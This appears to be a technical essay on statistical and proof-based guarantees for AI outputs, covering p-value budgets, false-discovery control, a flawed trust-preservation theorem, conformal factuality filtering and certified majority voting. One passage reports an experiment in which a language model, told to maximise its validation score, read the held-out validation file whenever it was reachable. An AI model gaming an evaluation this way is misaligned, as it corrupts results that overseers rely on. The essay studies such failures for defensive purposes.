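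The rule for "and" needs more caution. For the claim that the new drug differs from both older ones, it gives the smaller of the two p-values. That value limits the chance of two such extreme results if the new drug differs from neither older drug, but not if it differs from only one. With p-values of 0.01 and 0.6, the rule yields a belief at level 0.01 that the drug differs from both, even though the second comparison gave little evidence of a difference. Statisticians normally use the larger p-value for such a claim.

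*StatWhy* applies the logic to programs written in OCaml. The programmer adds annotations that state each test's requirements and what the result should show, and the tool passes the resulting proof obligations to automatic solvers. One example program tests the same hypothesis on two datasets and reports the lower p-value, such as 0.03 when the two values are 0.03 and 0.40. StatWhy does not verify 0.03 as the p-value, because the history contains two tests, but it does verify the sum, 0.43. The firm's trick of testing several batches and showing the best one works the same way. Verification takes about nine seconds for programs with two to ten hypotheses.

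Adding p-values also protects against optional stopping, but the sum can't recover from a bad start, as a gambler's capital can. If the first p-value is 0.06, the sum will stay above 0.05 regardless of the later data. For the suspicious die, the two-sided p-value is about 0.03 after ten throws and 0.23 after thirty, so an analyst who has looked twice can report only 0.26. That is a sensible conclusion here, but if the die really were loaded, a third look at a thousand throws could not lower the sum.

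StatWhy proves that the program combines its p-values correctly and that the annotations include the requirements of every test. It assumes that the test functions are correct. It cannot prove that a population follows a normal distribution or that a dataset is a proper sample from it, so the analyst has to declare these things, and the tool reminds the analyst to check them. In its simplest examples, the analyst also declares that the history of tests is empty at the start. The tool cannot detect a test that someone ran the day before in another program.

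### A budget for thousands of hypotheses

Some AI systems now propose hypotheses, write the code to test them and report the results. If such a system tests two thousand false hypotheses overnight at the 5 per cent level, about a hundred will look like discoveries. Adding up two thousand p-values would leave nothing to report. A more practical aim is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the average share of the reported discoveries that are false:

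FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)],

where R is the number of discoveries, V is the number of false ones and E stands for the average over repetitions of the whole campaign. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, describes a software architecture that builds this limit into the research system.

It uses a method called LORD, by Javanmard and Montanari, which treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends part of the budget and each discovery earns some back. The size of the payment is the threshold that the p-value must meet:

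α_t = γ_t × W₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ γ_(t − τ).

Here t is the number of the test, α is the target rate, W₀ is the starting budget, and the sum runs over the times τ of all earlier discoveries. The weights γ add up to 1 and shrink with time, so a recent discovery raises the next threshold more than an old one. In Sargsyan's illustration, the first threshold is 0.00027. The first p-value, 0.00009, is below it and counts as a discovery, which raises the second threshold to 0.00247. The next p-value, 0.048, is below the usual limit of 0.05 but above this threshold, so it does not count.

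Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, a tenth of them true. With a fixed limit of 0.05, 41 per cent of discoveries were false. LORD reduced this to 1.1 per cent, well below the 5 per cent target, but found only 29 per cent of the true effects, compared with 64 per cent for the fixed limit.

The program is written so that nobody can run a test without updating the budget, and the theory behind it has a proof in Lean. According to Sargsyan, this is the first machine-checked proof of a theorem of this kind. The theorem has four conditions, and the architecture secures them in different ways:

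| Condition | How the architecture secures it |
|---|---|
| Thresholds depend only on earlier results | The types of the program rule out anything else |
| New p-values are independent of earlier decisions | Each hypothesis gets its own validation data, set aside in advance |
| The thresholds stay within the budget | Proved in Lean for real numbers; proved for computer arithmetic if a safety margin is met |
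| P-values are valid when there is no effect | Assumed, with support from simulations |

The safety margin matters because computers round numbers. Sargsyan found a case in which, without the margin, a threshold exceeded the budget by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The margin in the experiments was at least eight times the required size.

An invalid p-value does far more damage. In one case study, a popular test treated thirty overlapping parts of the same data as independent and produced three discoveries, with p-values below 0.0001. A valid test on separate data gave p-values between 0.125 and 1 for the same hypotheses. The budget was accounted for correctly both times. In simulations without any real effect, the popular test rejected 37 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level, compared with 4.9 per cent for the valid test.

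The independence condition also fails if the system can read its validation data early. Sargsyan instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to maximise its validation score and load any test data it could find. Every working program the model wrote read the validation file when it was accessible, and none could do so inside a sandbox that removed the file. The sandbox is a separate component that the main system does not yet use.

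The Lean result covers the full false discovery rate only if the thresholds do not adapt to earlier discoveries, and LORD's do. For adaptive thresholds, the Lean proof gives a weaker bound, which compares the average number of false discoveries with the average number of all discoveries. The stronger claim rests on Javanmard and Montanari's proof on paper. The Lean guarantee also requires the number of tests to be fixed in advance, so it does not cover a system that stops searching as soon as its list of discoveries looks impressive. Sargsyan leaves that case to future work.

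## Whether trust in the parts carries over to the whole

A spreadsheet could make the trust rule's comparison, so the case for building it into a proof system depends on what the system can derive from a verdict. So far, every verdict has been about a single process.

Suppose the hospital wants one model to pick out the facts in a patient's notes and a second to write the discharge letter. If the firm has derived Trust for each model, and the calculus has a sound way to derive Trust for the pair from those results, the hospital learns something about the combined system before anyone has run it. D'Asaro and colleagues claim to provide such a way in a theorem called Output Preservation, with a corollary about the trust rule.

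### The preservation theorem and its proof

The theorem covers three kinds of step. Conjunction and dependence elimination multiply two frequencies, while dependence introduction only records that one output depends on another and leaves the frequency unchanged. According to the theorem, if every frequency going into a step is less than ε from its expected probability, the resulting frequency is also less than ε from its own expected probability. By the corollary, a tester who can derive Trust for the inputs can also derive it for the result.

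The attraction is that ε stays the same. A designer could chain together any number of trusted parts, and the tolerance would never have to grow. For conjunction, the proof relies on this inequality, in which f₁ and f₂ are the two frequencies and a₁ and a₂ the intended probabilities:

|f₁f₂ − a₁a₂| ≤ max(|f₁ − a₁|, |f₂ − a₂|).

The inequality is false. Suppose two components should never fail, so both intended probabilities are 1, but each succeeds in 90 out of 100 runs. With a tolerance of 0.15 both pass, because each gap is 0.1. The pair has a frequency of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 against an intended probability of 1, so its gap is 0.19 and the rule gives UTrust. This can also happen when the intended probabilities are below 1. If both are 0.9 and each component has a frequency of 0.8, both components pass, but the pair fails with a gap of 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17.

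The proof uses the same inequality for dependence elimination, where it fails for the same numbers. Of the three steps, only dependence introduction is safe, because it changes nothing that the trust rule uses.

A correct bound takes one line of algebra:

f₁f₂ − a₁a₂ = f₁(f₂ − a₂) + a₂(f₁ − a₁).

Since f₁ and a₂ are at most 1, the gap of the pair is at most the sum of the two gaps. The mistake is easy to miss because, by the same formula, the false inequality holds whenever f₁ + a₂ is at most 1. This is true of the two dice that D'Asaro and colleagues use to illustrate conjunction, where the numbers are 2/3 and 1/6. But components that people want to rely on have probabilities close to 1, and there the gap of the pair can be almost twice the gap of each part.

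Long-run convergence carries over from the parts to the whole. D'Asaro and colleagues prove separately that the frequencies of combined outputs converge to their expected probabilities. The sum bound is consistent with this, since if two gaps shrink to zero, so does their sum. But a certificate rests on a finite number of runs.

### Steps that add, subtract and divide

D'Asaro and colleagues claimed in their preprint that trust is also preserved by a fourth step, the elimination of "or", which subtracts one frequency from another. Suppose the firm's model may also refuse to answer, and the targets are 0.90 for "right" and 0.05 for "refused", hence 0.95 for "right or refused". In a hundred runs, 90 answers are right or refused, and ten of these are refusals. Both frequencies are 0.05 from their targets, so they pass with a tolerance of 0.06. Subtraction leaves 80 right answers, a frequency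 0.10 from its target, which exceeds the tolerance. The gaps add up because the frequency of "right or refused" is below its target and the frequency of "refused" is above its own.

The journal version drops this step from the theorem but keeps the claim about products. It also adds a warning about the rule for introducing "or", where frequencies add.

| Step | Effect on the frequencies | Preprint | Journal version | What holds |
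|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence introduction | none | preserved | preserved | the gap stays the same |
| Conjunction | multiplies | preserved | preserved | gaps can add up |
| Dependence elimination | multiplies | preserved | preserved | gaps can add up |
| "Or" elimination | subtracts | preserved | no claim | gaps can add up |
| "Or" introduction | adds | no claim | not preserved | gaps can add up |

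Neither version includes a claim about conjunction elimination, which recovers one component's frequency by dividing the pair's frequency by the other component's. This omission is wise because division can make a gap many times larger. For example, if a pair has a frequency of 0.04 instead of 0.05, and one component has a frequency of 0.11 instead of 0.10, the other component's frequency comes out at 0.36 instead of 0.50.

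For all the steps in the table, a rule that adds the tolerances would be correct. For conjunction it could look like this, with the tolerance written as a subscript on the verdict:

```
Γ ⊢ Trust_ε(t_n : α_f)      Δ ⊢ Trust_δ(u_n : β_g)
----------------------------------------------------
   Γ, Δ ⊢ Trust_(ε+δ)(⟨t, u⟩_n : (α × β)_(f·g))
```

TPTND can't currently express this rule because its verdicts leave out the tolerances that a checker would need to add. Genco and Primiero's `Trust?` includes the tolerance in its type, so their calculus would be easier to extend. With that extension, the hospital would see that the two components above, each with a tolerance of 0.15, support a verdict about the pair only at a tolerance of 0.30.

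The risk of a misleading test also adds up across components. After 738 runs of each of two components, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent confidence for each that its observed frequency is within 0.05 of its true probability. The confidence that both frequencies are within that margin is at least 90 per cent, and when they are, their product is within 0.10 of the product of the true probabilities.

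### Multiplying frequencies is not counting pairs

The conjunction rule has another fault, which a wider tolerance does not fix. Suppose we toss two coins together twice, and both land heads the first time and tails the second. Each coin landed heads half the time, so the rule gives "heads, heads" a frequency of 1/4. But that pair came up on one of the two tosses, so its actual frequency is 1/2. If the second coin had landed tails first and then heads, the pair would never have come up. With only two tosses of the pair, the frequency cannot be 1/4.

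The same thing happens in the example D'Asaro and colleagues use to introduce their model of processes. One coin lands heads in two of three throws, another lands tails in one of three, and the rule gives "heads, tails" a frequency of 2/9 over three throws. But a frequency over three pairs of throws must be a multiple of 1/3. If we match the throws in the order the paper lists them, "heads, tails" came up once, a frequency of 1/3.

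For the two dice, the product does match the count of pairs, but this depends on the order of the results. In 18 throws, the first die shows a 1 twelve times and the second shows a 2 three times. If one die's results had come in a different order, the pair could have appeared anywhere from zero to three times.

The product comes from matching every throw of one coin with every throw of the other, which gives nine combinations, two of them "heads, tails". If the coins are independent, this estimates the joint probability better than three matched pairs do, because it uses more of the data. But it assumes independence, while a frequency is supposed to record what happened. A dependence between the two processes would also show up in the count of matched pairs, not in the product.

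Test results for two models don't determine the hospital's verdict on the two together, even when the results come from the same runs. Suppose the model that finds the facts and the model that writes the letter were each right in seven of ten runs, each against a target of 0.9. The target for both together is 0.81. Multiplying the two frequencies gives 0.49, or 4.9 good results in ten, but the real number could be as low as four, if the models never failed on the same patient, or as high as seven, if they always did. With the exact binomial interval, four good results lead to UTrust, while five are just enough for Trust because the interval for five in ten ends at 0.813.

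This also damages TPTND's subject reduction theorem, which links the rules that describe what processes do to the rules that derive judgements about them. Under the theorem, if the calculus can derive every frequency on record before a process rule applies, it can derive every frequency on record afterwards. For conjunction, the proof returns to the individual runs, pairs them, and applies the sampling rule to "suitably chosen premises" to reach the desired frequency.

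For a frequency of 2/9 over three pairs, no such premises exist. According to the proof, every derivation of a frequency ends in sampling or update, and these rules can only produce a whole number of successes divided by the number of runs. For this step, therefore, the theorem is false and its proof is invalid. Where the product is a possible frequency, as with the dice, the phrase "suitably chosen" is still worrying, because a tester who chooses how to pair the runs of the two processes can look for a pairing that gives the wanted number.

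An obvious repair is to let the process rule count pairs, so that sampling would reproduce its result exactly. But the frequency of the pair would no longer follow from the frequencies of its parts, so the tester would have to run the two together and test the pair like any other process, which the sceptic's spreadsheet can do. Keeping the product preserves the inference from parts to whole, but only if the processes are independent, and TPTND assumes that any two processes with different names are. If the hospital uses one language model for both jobs and gives it two names, the calculus treats its mistakes as unrelated, although the same badly written notes may cause errors in both jobs.

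### Proof systems that add up the errors

The philosopher Ernest Adams defined the uncertainty of a statement as 1 minus its probability. He showed that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, whether or not the premises are independent. If two premises each have a probability of 0.95, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90. This follows from the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities.

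Boričić (2016), in *Inference Rules for Probability Logic*, builds this kind of accounting into natural deduction. In her system, `A[a, b]` means that the probability of A lies between a and b. Her introduction rule for "and" is

```
A[a, b]      B[c, d]
-----------------------------
(A ∧ B)[a + c − 1, min(b, d)]
```

The lower limit applies when the failures of A and B never coincide, and the upper limit applies when they overlap as much as possible. With 0.7 for both statements, the limits are 0.4 and 0.7, matching the hospital's four and seven good results out of ten. Boričić proves that nobody can narrow these limits without further information. She also proves the system sound and complete, meaning that a set of such statements is consistent exactly when some assignment of probabilities satisfies all of them.

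The rule for drawing a conclusion from an if-then statement has the same lower limit, a + c − 1. Let F stand for "the model finds the right facts", L for "the letter is right" and S for "the summary for the patient is right". If tests support a probability of at least 0.95 at each stage, the derivation is

```
1  F[0.95, 1]            test of the first model
2  (F → L)[0.95, 1]      test of the second model
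3  L[0.90, 1]            →-elimination, 1, 2
4  (L → S)[0.95, 1]      test of the third model
5  S[0.85, 1]            →-elimination, 3, 4
```

In classical logic, the formula F → L in line 2 counts as true whenever F is false, so its probability is at least as high as the share of right letters among cases with the right facts. A test of the second model on correct facts can therefore support line 2. A checker only has to repeat two additions, and each line shows how much of the guarantee is left.

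Boričić later developed a more compact notation, which D'Asaro and colleagues describe in their survey of related work. A number n on the sign ⊢ means that the step from assumptions to conclusion has a probability of at least 1 − nε, for a fixed ε. With ε = 0.05, the lower limits in the derivation would correspond to n = 1, 1, 2, 1 and 3, so n is the number of doubtful items on which a line depends. The 2016 union-bound logic of Gilles Barthe and colleagues tracks error probabilities in programs in a similar way. Each judgement in this Hoare logic includes a limit on the probability that the program fails to produce its stated result, and the limits add when one program runs after another.

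Boričić's system can also reveal conflicts. One of her rules combines two intervals for the same statement by taking their overlap, and if there is none, the premises are inconsistent. Suppose the hospital runs all three stages together a hundred times and gets 70 right summaries. The exact interval is 0.60 to 0.79, which doesn't overlap with the interval of 0.85 to 1 in line 5. At least one premise must be wrong, either because a component test was unrepresentative or because a sample was unlucky. TPTND, by contrast, allows opposite verdicts to coexist.

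### Twenty steps in a row

AI systems often carry out a task in many steps, each of which uses the results of earlier ones. If each of twenty steps is right with probability 0.95 and the steps are independent, all twenty are right with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The union bound gives a lower bound of only 1 − 20 × 0.05 = 0. If each step has a target of 1, a frequency of 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.06, every step passes, and applying the preservation theorem repeatedly would put the whole within 0.06 of 1, even though the product of the frequencies is 0.64 below 1.

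The three possibilities in this table all have steps with the same accuracy of 0.95.

| How the failures are related | Probability that all twenty steps are right |
|---|---|
| No two steps ever fail in the same run | 0 |
| Failures are independent | 0.36 |
| All steps fail in the same runs | 0.95 |

In the first row, every run contains exactly one failure, which would be strange in practice. Failures are more likely to bunch together, since a difficult task may make several steps fail at once, and bunching makes the whole more reliable than 0.36. A greater danger is that the 0.95 figure may be wrong. A tester usually measures a step on well-prepared inputs, but in the chain the step receives the previous step's output, which may look different even when it is correct.

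An exact calculation of the chance that every step is right multiplies the accuracy of the first step by the accuracy of the second in runs where the first was right, then by the accuracy of the third in runs where both were right, and so on. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) has a conjunction rule of this form in a successor to TPTND called Typed Natural Deduction for Probabilistic Queries, or TNDPQ. In its example, a person of a certain description has a 0.50 probability of being a woman and, if a woman, a 0.60 probability of getting a loan, so the probability of both is 0.30. The rule doesn't require the steps to be independent, but it does require the conditional probability of each step given the earlier ones. For the twentieth step of a chain, a tester could only measure that by running the first nineteen.

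The union bound becomes useful when failures are rare. It guarantees that the whole chain is right with probability 0.9 if each of the twenty steps has a failure rate of at most 0.005. Under independence the limit would be 0.00525, so the worst-case assumption makes the requirement only slightly stricter. Testing the steps separately, however, takes far more runs than testing the whole chain. If the tester wants at most a 5 per cent risk of error over all twenty tests, each test gets a twentieth of that, and each step has to complete 1,196 runs without a failure, for a total of 23,920. Testing the chain as a whole against the same limit of 0.9 takes 29 runs without a failure.

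If the hospital can run the whole system and grade its outputs, testing it directly is better than inferring from tests of its parts whether to trust it. Arguing from the parts is worthwhile when a component appears in many systems, since one test then serves all of them, or when the finished system is too dangerous or too slow to run often.

A proof system with a sound rule for statistical premises is most useful when many of the steps are not AI. Suppose eighteen of the twenty steps are ordinary programs proved correct, and the other two are language models, each with a tested failure rate of at most 0.05. The proved steps add nothing to the sum of the failure rates, so the whole is right with probability at least 0.90. The proof system can hold the eighteen proofs and the two tests in a single derivation, and its checker makes sure that none of the twenty is missing. A spreadsheet could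 do the sum, but it couldn't check that the two models' errors are the only ones to count. This answers the sceptic, though more modestly than the preservation theorem did.

### When someone copies the system

The hospital may also want to alter a model it trusts, for example by retraining it on its own letters. In TPTND the retrained model is a new process, and no rule extends the old verdict to it. Ceragioli and Primiero developed TNDPQ to address this limitation. They treat the altered system as a copy of the original and ask how much of the original's trustworthiness it keeps.

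Their example is a bank with a credit-scoring model that performs well overall but discriminates against some groups defined by ethnicity and marital status. The bank trains another model on the same historical data with different settings. It also trains the original again on data from a local branch. These are the two kinds of copy in the theory, one with a new learning algorithm and one with a new training set. Ceragioli and Primiero change only one of these at a time, so that they can tell what caused a difference. A judgement in their notation,

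`Γ ⊢ A_σ(t) : β_f`,

means that algorithm A, trained on the data Γ, gives a person with the description σ a probability f of having the value β for the attribute t. (In TPTND, Γ was a target distribution. Here it is a training set.)

They distinguish four grades of trustworthy copy: justifiably, equally, weakly and almost trustworthy. The grade depends on how many of the original's outputs the copy preserves and how similar the outputs are. They also examine copies of copies, where errors can again add up if similarity means staying within a fixed tolerance. For example, if the original approves an applicant with probability 0.90, a copy with 0.86 and a copy of that copy with 0.82, each copy is within 0.05 of its predecessor, but the second copy is 0.08 from the original.

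Earlier research by Angius and Primiero, which Ceragioli and Primiero summarise, found that an inexact copy of a computational system violates every safety or liveness property that the original violates, but may also violate ones that the original satisfies. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. If the copy satisfies one of these properties, the original must too, but someone who adapts a trusted system needs to infer the copy's properties from the original's, and that inference can fail. For machine learning systems, whose behaviour varies, Ceragioli and Primiero say that only weaker forms of preservation are available.

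Similarity to the original is also a doubtful standard when the original has faults. A perfect copy of the bank's model would discriminate against the same groups. Ceragioli and Primiero describe two sentencing systems trained on the same cases, only one of which ignores the defendant's ethnicity. The two may recommend different sentences for the same person, and a measure of similarity does not show whether the difference is an improvement.

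Whether a tester detects a difference between two systems also depends on which queries the tester compares. TNDPQ has a rule for descriptions that contain "or", which takes a weighted average over the alternatives. This rule can derive the 0.75 for process C that TPTND could not reach. In one example, the system gives 27-year-old women who are not white, and who are married or divorced, a 0.60 probability of getting a loan. For the divorced women alone, the probability is 0.40. Since 45 per cent of 27-year-old women who are not white are married and 10 per cent are divorced, the probability for the married women must be about 0.64. A copy of the system that gave married women 0.56 and divorced women 0.78 would also average 0.60. A tester who compared the two systems only on the broader description would find no difference, although the copy had reversed which group it favours.

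## Guarantees for single answers rather than for the process

A doctor at the hospital is about to sign a discharge letter that the model has written. Large, honestly run tests have shown that the model gets 90 per cent of its letters right. Suppose it gets 99 per cent right for routine patients but only 54 per cent for difficult ones, and four patients in five are routine. The overall figure is still 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90, but a letter about a difficult patient is almost as likely to be wrong as right. Even for routine patients, one letter in a hundred is wrong, and the doctor can't tell from the overall figure whether this is the one.

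Several methods deal with this by adding a check to the answering procedure. If the check fails on a given question, the procedure abstains or shortens its answer. The methods differ greatly in what the doctor may conclude when the check passes.

### A theorem about one picture

An attacker can usually make an image classifier name the wrong object by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to turn any classifier into one whose answer for a given picture provably stays the same under every change up to a certain size.

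The new, "smoothed" classifier g adds random noise to the pixels and returns the class that the original classifier is most likely to choose for the noisy copies. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the original classifier chooses "cat" for these copies with a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then g returns "cat" for every altered picture whose distance from the original is less than

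R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that has a share p of the area under the standard normal curve to its left, so it is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.28 for p = 0.9. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The theorem holds because the distributions of noisy copies of two similar pictures largely overlap, so a classifier that labels most copies of one picture "cat" can't label most copies of the other something else. Cohen and colleagues worked out the least favourable classifier for a given p and found that it still labels most noisy copies "cat" for any picture within distance R of the original. They also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

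Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure needs a statistical test. It classifies 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class, then another 100,000 to find a lower confidence bound for the probability of that class, with a 0.1 per cent risk of error. If 80,000 of these copies come out as "cat", the bound is 0.796, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.41. If only 50,300 do, the bound is 0.498 and the procedure abstains. In the style of TPTND, the rule would be:

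```
k of n noisy copies of x have class c      p = lower bound(k, n)      p > 1/2
------------------------------------------------------------------------------
      g(x + δ) = c   for every change δ smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p)
```

The conclusion covers infinitely many untested pictures, which a count alone could not do. The rule also has a safer premise than the trust rule, because the procedure generates the noise itself and so can make the runs independent, whereas someone testing another person's model has to assume independence.

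Cohen and colleagues tried the method on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right for 67 per cent of them. For 49 per cent, it was right and had a certificate against every change smaller than 0.5. At a distance of 1, enough to turn one black pixel white or to shift a thousand pixels by 8 of 255 brightness levels, the highest share that was both right and certified was 37 per cent. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

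A version that needs less computation returns the class without a radius. It abstained for 12 per cent of the photographs with 100 noisy copies, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. Adding copies does less to increase the radius. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same class, the lower bound is about 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ.

The 0.1 per cent risk comes only from the random noise, so it applies to each picture separately, including difficult ones. But the certificate does not guarantee that the class is right. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a particular cat for a dog, the procedure may well certify "dog". Cohen and colleagues needed photographs with known classes to calculate the 49 per cent figure, which is an ordinary frequency over a test set.

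Other researchers soon extended the method. Cohen and colleagues mention a more general theorem, published shortly after their own, that limits how fast the smoothed probability of a class can change as the picture changes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that enlarged the radius by training on adversarially altered pictures or by choosing the amount of noise that maximises it. Normal noise of equal strength in all directions certifies only ball-shaped regions, so some researchers used other kinds of noise to certify other shapes. Others proved negative results about smoothing.

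### Removing claims until the rest is probably true

A language model's answer usually contains several claims, and one false claim doesn't make the others useless. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, remove the least certain claims until everything that remains is true with a chosen probability. They adapted conformal prediction, a statistical technique that normally returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For free text such a set would be enormous, but a vague statement can represent it, as "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" represents every answer that names a specific town or farm in the state.

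In practice, the method has five steps:

1. GPT-4 answers a question, and a further prompt splits the answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a score. In one version, the procedure asks GPT-4 the same question five more times and counts how many of the new answers contain the claim.
3. For a set of calibration questions, people mark every claim as true or false. The highest score of any false claim is the question's safe threshold, because removing all claims with that score or a lower one leaves only true claims.
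4. The procedure sorts the safe thresholds and picks one of them.
5. For a new question, it removes every claim that does not score above the chosen threshold, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a text.

With n calibration questions and a permitted error rate α, the procedure picks the threshold at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest and rounding up. For 100 questions and an error rate of 10 per cent, this is

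⌈101 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈90.9⌉ = 91.

The new question also has a safe threshold, which is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined order. The probability that it is no higher than the 91st calibration threshold is therefore 91/101, or 0.901. Using the 90th would give 0.891, which is just too low. The argument holds even if the scores are poor, but the procedure then has to remove more.

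Mohri and Hashimoto took 50 questions from each of three collections and checked GPT-4's claims themselves. For short biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no false claims from about a quarter to about 80 per cent and kept around half of the claims. Filtering raised that share by about 15 percentage points for questions that people had typed into Google, while removing a quarter of the claims, and by a similar amount for mathematics problems, while removing only a tenth.

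The guarantee is an average over questions, so it would not help the doctor with the difficult patient. A filter that left 99 per cent of routine letters and 54 per cent of difficult ones free of false claims would satisfy it. The guarantee also no longer holds if the hospital calibrated the filter only on adults and then opens a children's ward. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) mentions later work that offers guarantees for particular groups of questions, and other work that relaxes the guaranteed level for some questions to keep more of the answer.

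The average includes empty answers, which count as correct because they contain nothing false. Suppose the filter removes everything from 40 of 100 letters and leaves a false claim in 10 of the other 60. It has met its target of 90 per cent, but only 50 of the 60 letters that a doctor can read (83 per cent) are correct. Omissions don't count as errors. If the model is unsure about a patient's penicillin allergy, the filter may delete the warning, and the letter will still count as factual.

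The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, and the hospital has only one. If the questions are independent draws, about one in eighteen sets of 100 questions gives a threshold whose true success rate is below 85 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that its own threshold achieves at least 90 per cent, the hospital can use the 96th smallest value instead of the 91st. The calculation is the same as for the firm, which needed 96 right answers in 100 to show an accuracy above 0.9.

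### Keeping the steps that a claim needs

Filtering claims one at a time can remove a step that an argument needs. Suppose a letter states that the patient weighs 70 kilograms, that the dose is 2 milligrams per kilogram and that the patient should therefore take 140 milligrams. If the filter deletes the second claim, the third loses its support, even if it is true.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, coherent factuality. An answer meets it if every claim follows from the earlier claims, the question, and accepted background knowledge. Their procedure has GPT-4o draw a graph with arrows from each claim to the claims that depend on it. The procedure then keeps a claim only if it also keeps everything that claim depends on. If the dose per kilogram is too uncertain to keep, the procedure also removes the 140-milligram figure.

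The threshold is chosen as before, except that calibration finds the point at which the kept part of the graph first fails the stricter standard. A claim's score can also reflect the scores of the claims that depend on it. The version that worked best at low error rates gives equal weight to the claim's own score and the median score of those claims.

On problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, the procedure kept close to 80 per cent of the claims when about 90 per cent of the filtered answers met the stricter standard. When 85 per cent met it, the procedure kept nearly 90 per cent of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter missed its targets under the stricter standard because it left some steps unsupported. The procedure generally removed more claims when it used a simpler graph, in which each claim depends on all the earlier ones.

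The formal guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the graph, because a bad graph only changes the threshold. This holds if people judge each kept set of claims as a whole. To save work, Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated with marks for single claims. Annotators gave these marks on the assumption that the supporting claims were true, so the marks depend on the graph. When people judged whole sets of claims from MATH, the success rates were within the theoretical limits. On a second collection of reasoning problems, which had only marks for single claims, the rates were somewhat outside them. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing graphs for long answers, and its graphs for biographies made no sense.

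An answer can meet the standard without solving the problem. At the 10 per cent error rate, only 64 per cent of the error-free answers contained a correct final result. A filter could also reach any target by emptying answers at random, since an empty answer contains no errors. If a quarter of the answers contain an error, emptying 60 per cent of all answers lowers the error rate to 10 per cent. A success rate therefore means little without the share of claims that survived the filter.

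The filtered answers were useful as starting points. GPT-4 originally made errors on 28 per cent of the problems. Its error rate fell to 10 per cent when it completed its own coherently filtered answers at the strictest setting, but only to 26 per cent with answers filtered by the older method. More recent work such as *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to control factuality while the model is reasoning.

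### When the majority is certain and wrong

Many systems put the same question to a model several times and return the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. In 2025, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan proposed a certificate for it. The system keeps sampling until the statistics show that the leading answer is the model's most probable one. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) develops a version that needs no list of possible answers in advance and lets the user stop sampling at any time.

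The user has to name the candidate answer before the test begins, for instance on the basis of a few separate samples. The test is a bet of the kind that protects against repeated looks at the data. After N votes for the candidate and M for its strongest rival, the gambler's capital is

(1 + λ)^N × (1 − λ)^M,

where λ is the stake, a number between 0 and 1. Votes for other answers leave it unchanged. The bet is against the hypothesis that the candidate is no more probable than the rival. With a total error rate of 5 per cent, the capital has to reach 60. At a stake of 0.5, 16 votes to 3 are enough, because 1.5¹⁶ × 0.5³ ≈ 82, but 15 to 3 are not.

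A rival may also exist that has not come up yet. The test therefore calculates a lower bound for the candidate's probability and an upper bound for the probability of any unseen answer, and it requires the first to be higher. After 19 samples, the upper bound is about 0.25. Each of the three parts of the test uses a third of the permitted error, which is why the capital must reach 3/0.05 = 60 instead of 20. (The full method spreads the capital over several stakes, because the best one depends on the unknown probabilities.)

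Ota and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two leading answers, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. If the candidate is not the most probable answer, the test will most likely never end, so a practical system has to abstain at some point. In simulations and on three question sets for language models, the error rate stayed within the limit, and the method did at least as well as competing methods.

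The certificate guarantees that an answer is the one the model is most likely to give, which Ota and colleagues distinguish from being correct. In their example, a model's score determines how soon a patient in an emergency department sees a doctor. If the model usually scores a certain kind of stroke too low, more samples will only confirm the low score.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a bound for the favourable case, in which the right answer is the most probable one. With b votes and at most m possible answers, the probability that the vote goes wrong is at most

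(m − 1) × exp(−bΔ²/2),

where Δ is the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most probable wrong one. If the right answer has probability 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.1, a vote of 100 samples fails at most 2.2 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that a wrong answer has probability 0.6 and the right one 0.3. A single sample is right 30 per cent of the time, but the majority vote of 100 samples is right less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With a well-chosen stake, Ota and colleagues' test would need about 80 samples on average to certify the wrong answer. The votes would look the same if the more common answer were right, so nobody can tell the two cases apart without knowing the right answer. The samples are statistically independent, but the same misconception in the model affects all of them.

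The unfavourable case may be common for hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting makes small language models worse on most of the hard science problems it examines.

### A generator that nobody has to trust

A formal proof gives a guarantee about a single answer that doesn't depend on how often the system is right. A program, usually a language model, proposes a proof, and a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects it. If the model produces a valid proof in 1 per cent of its attempts, 300 independent attempts give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A proof that passes is as trustworthy as one from a better model, because the model's accuracy affects only how often the system has to abstain.

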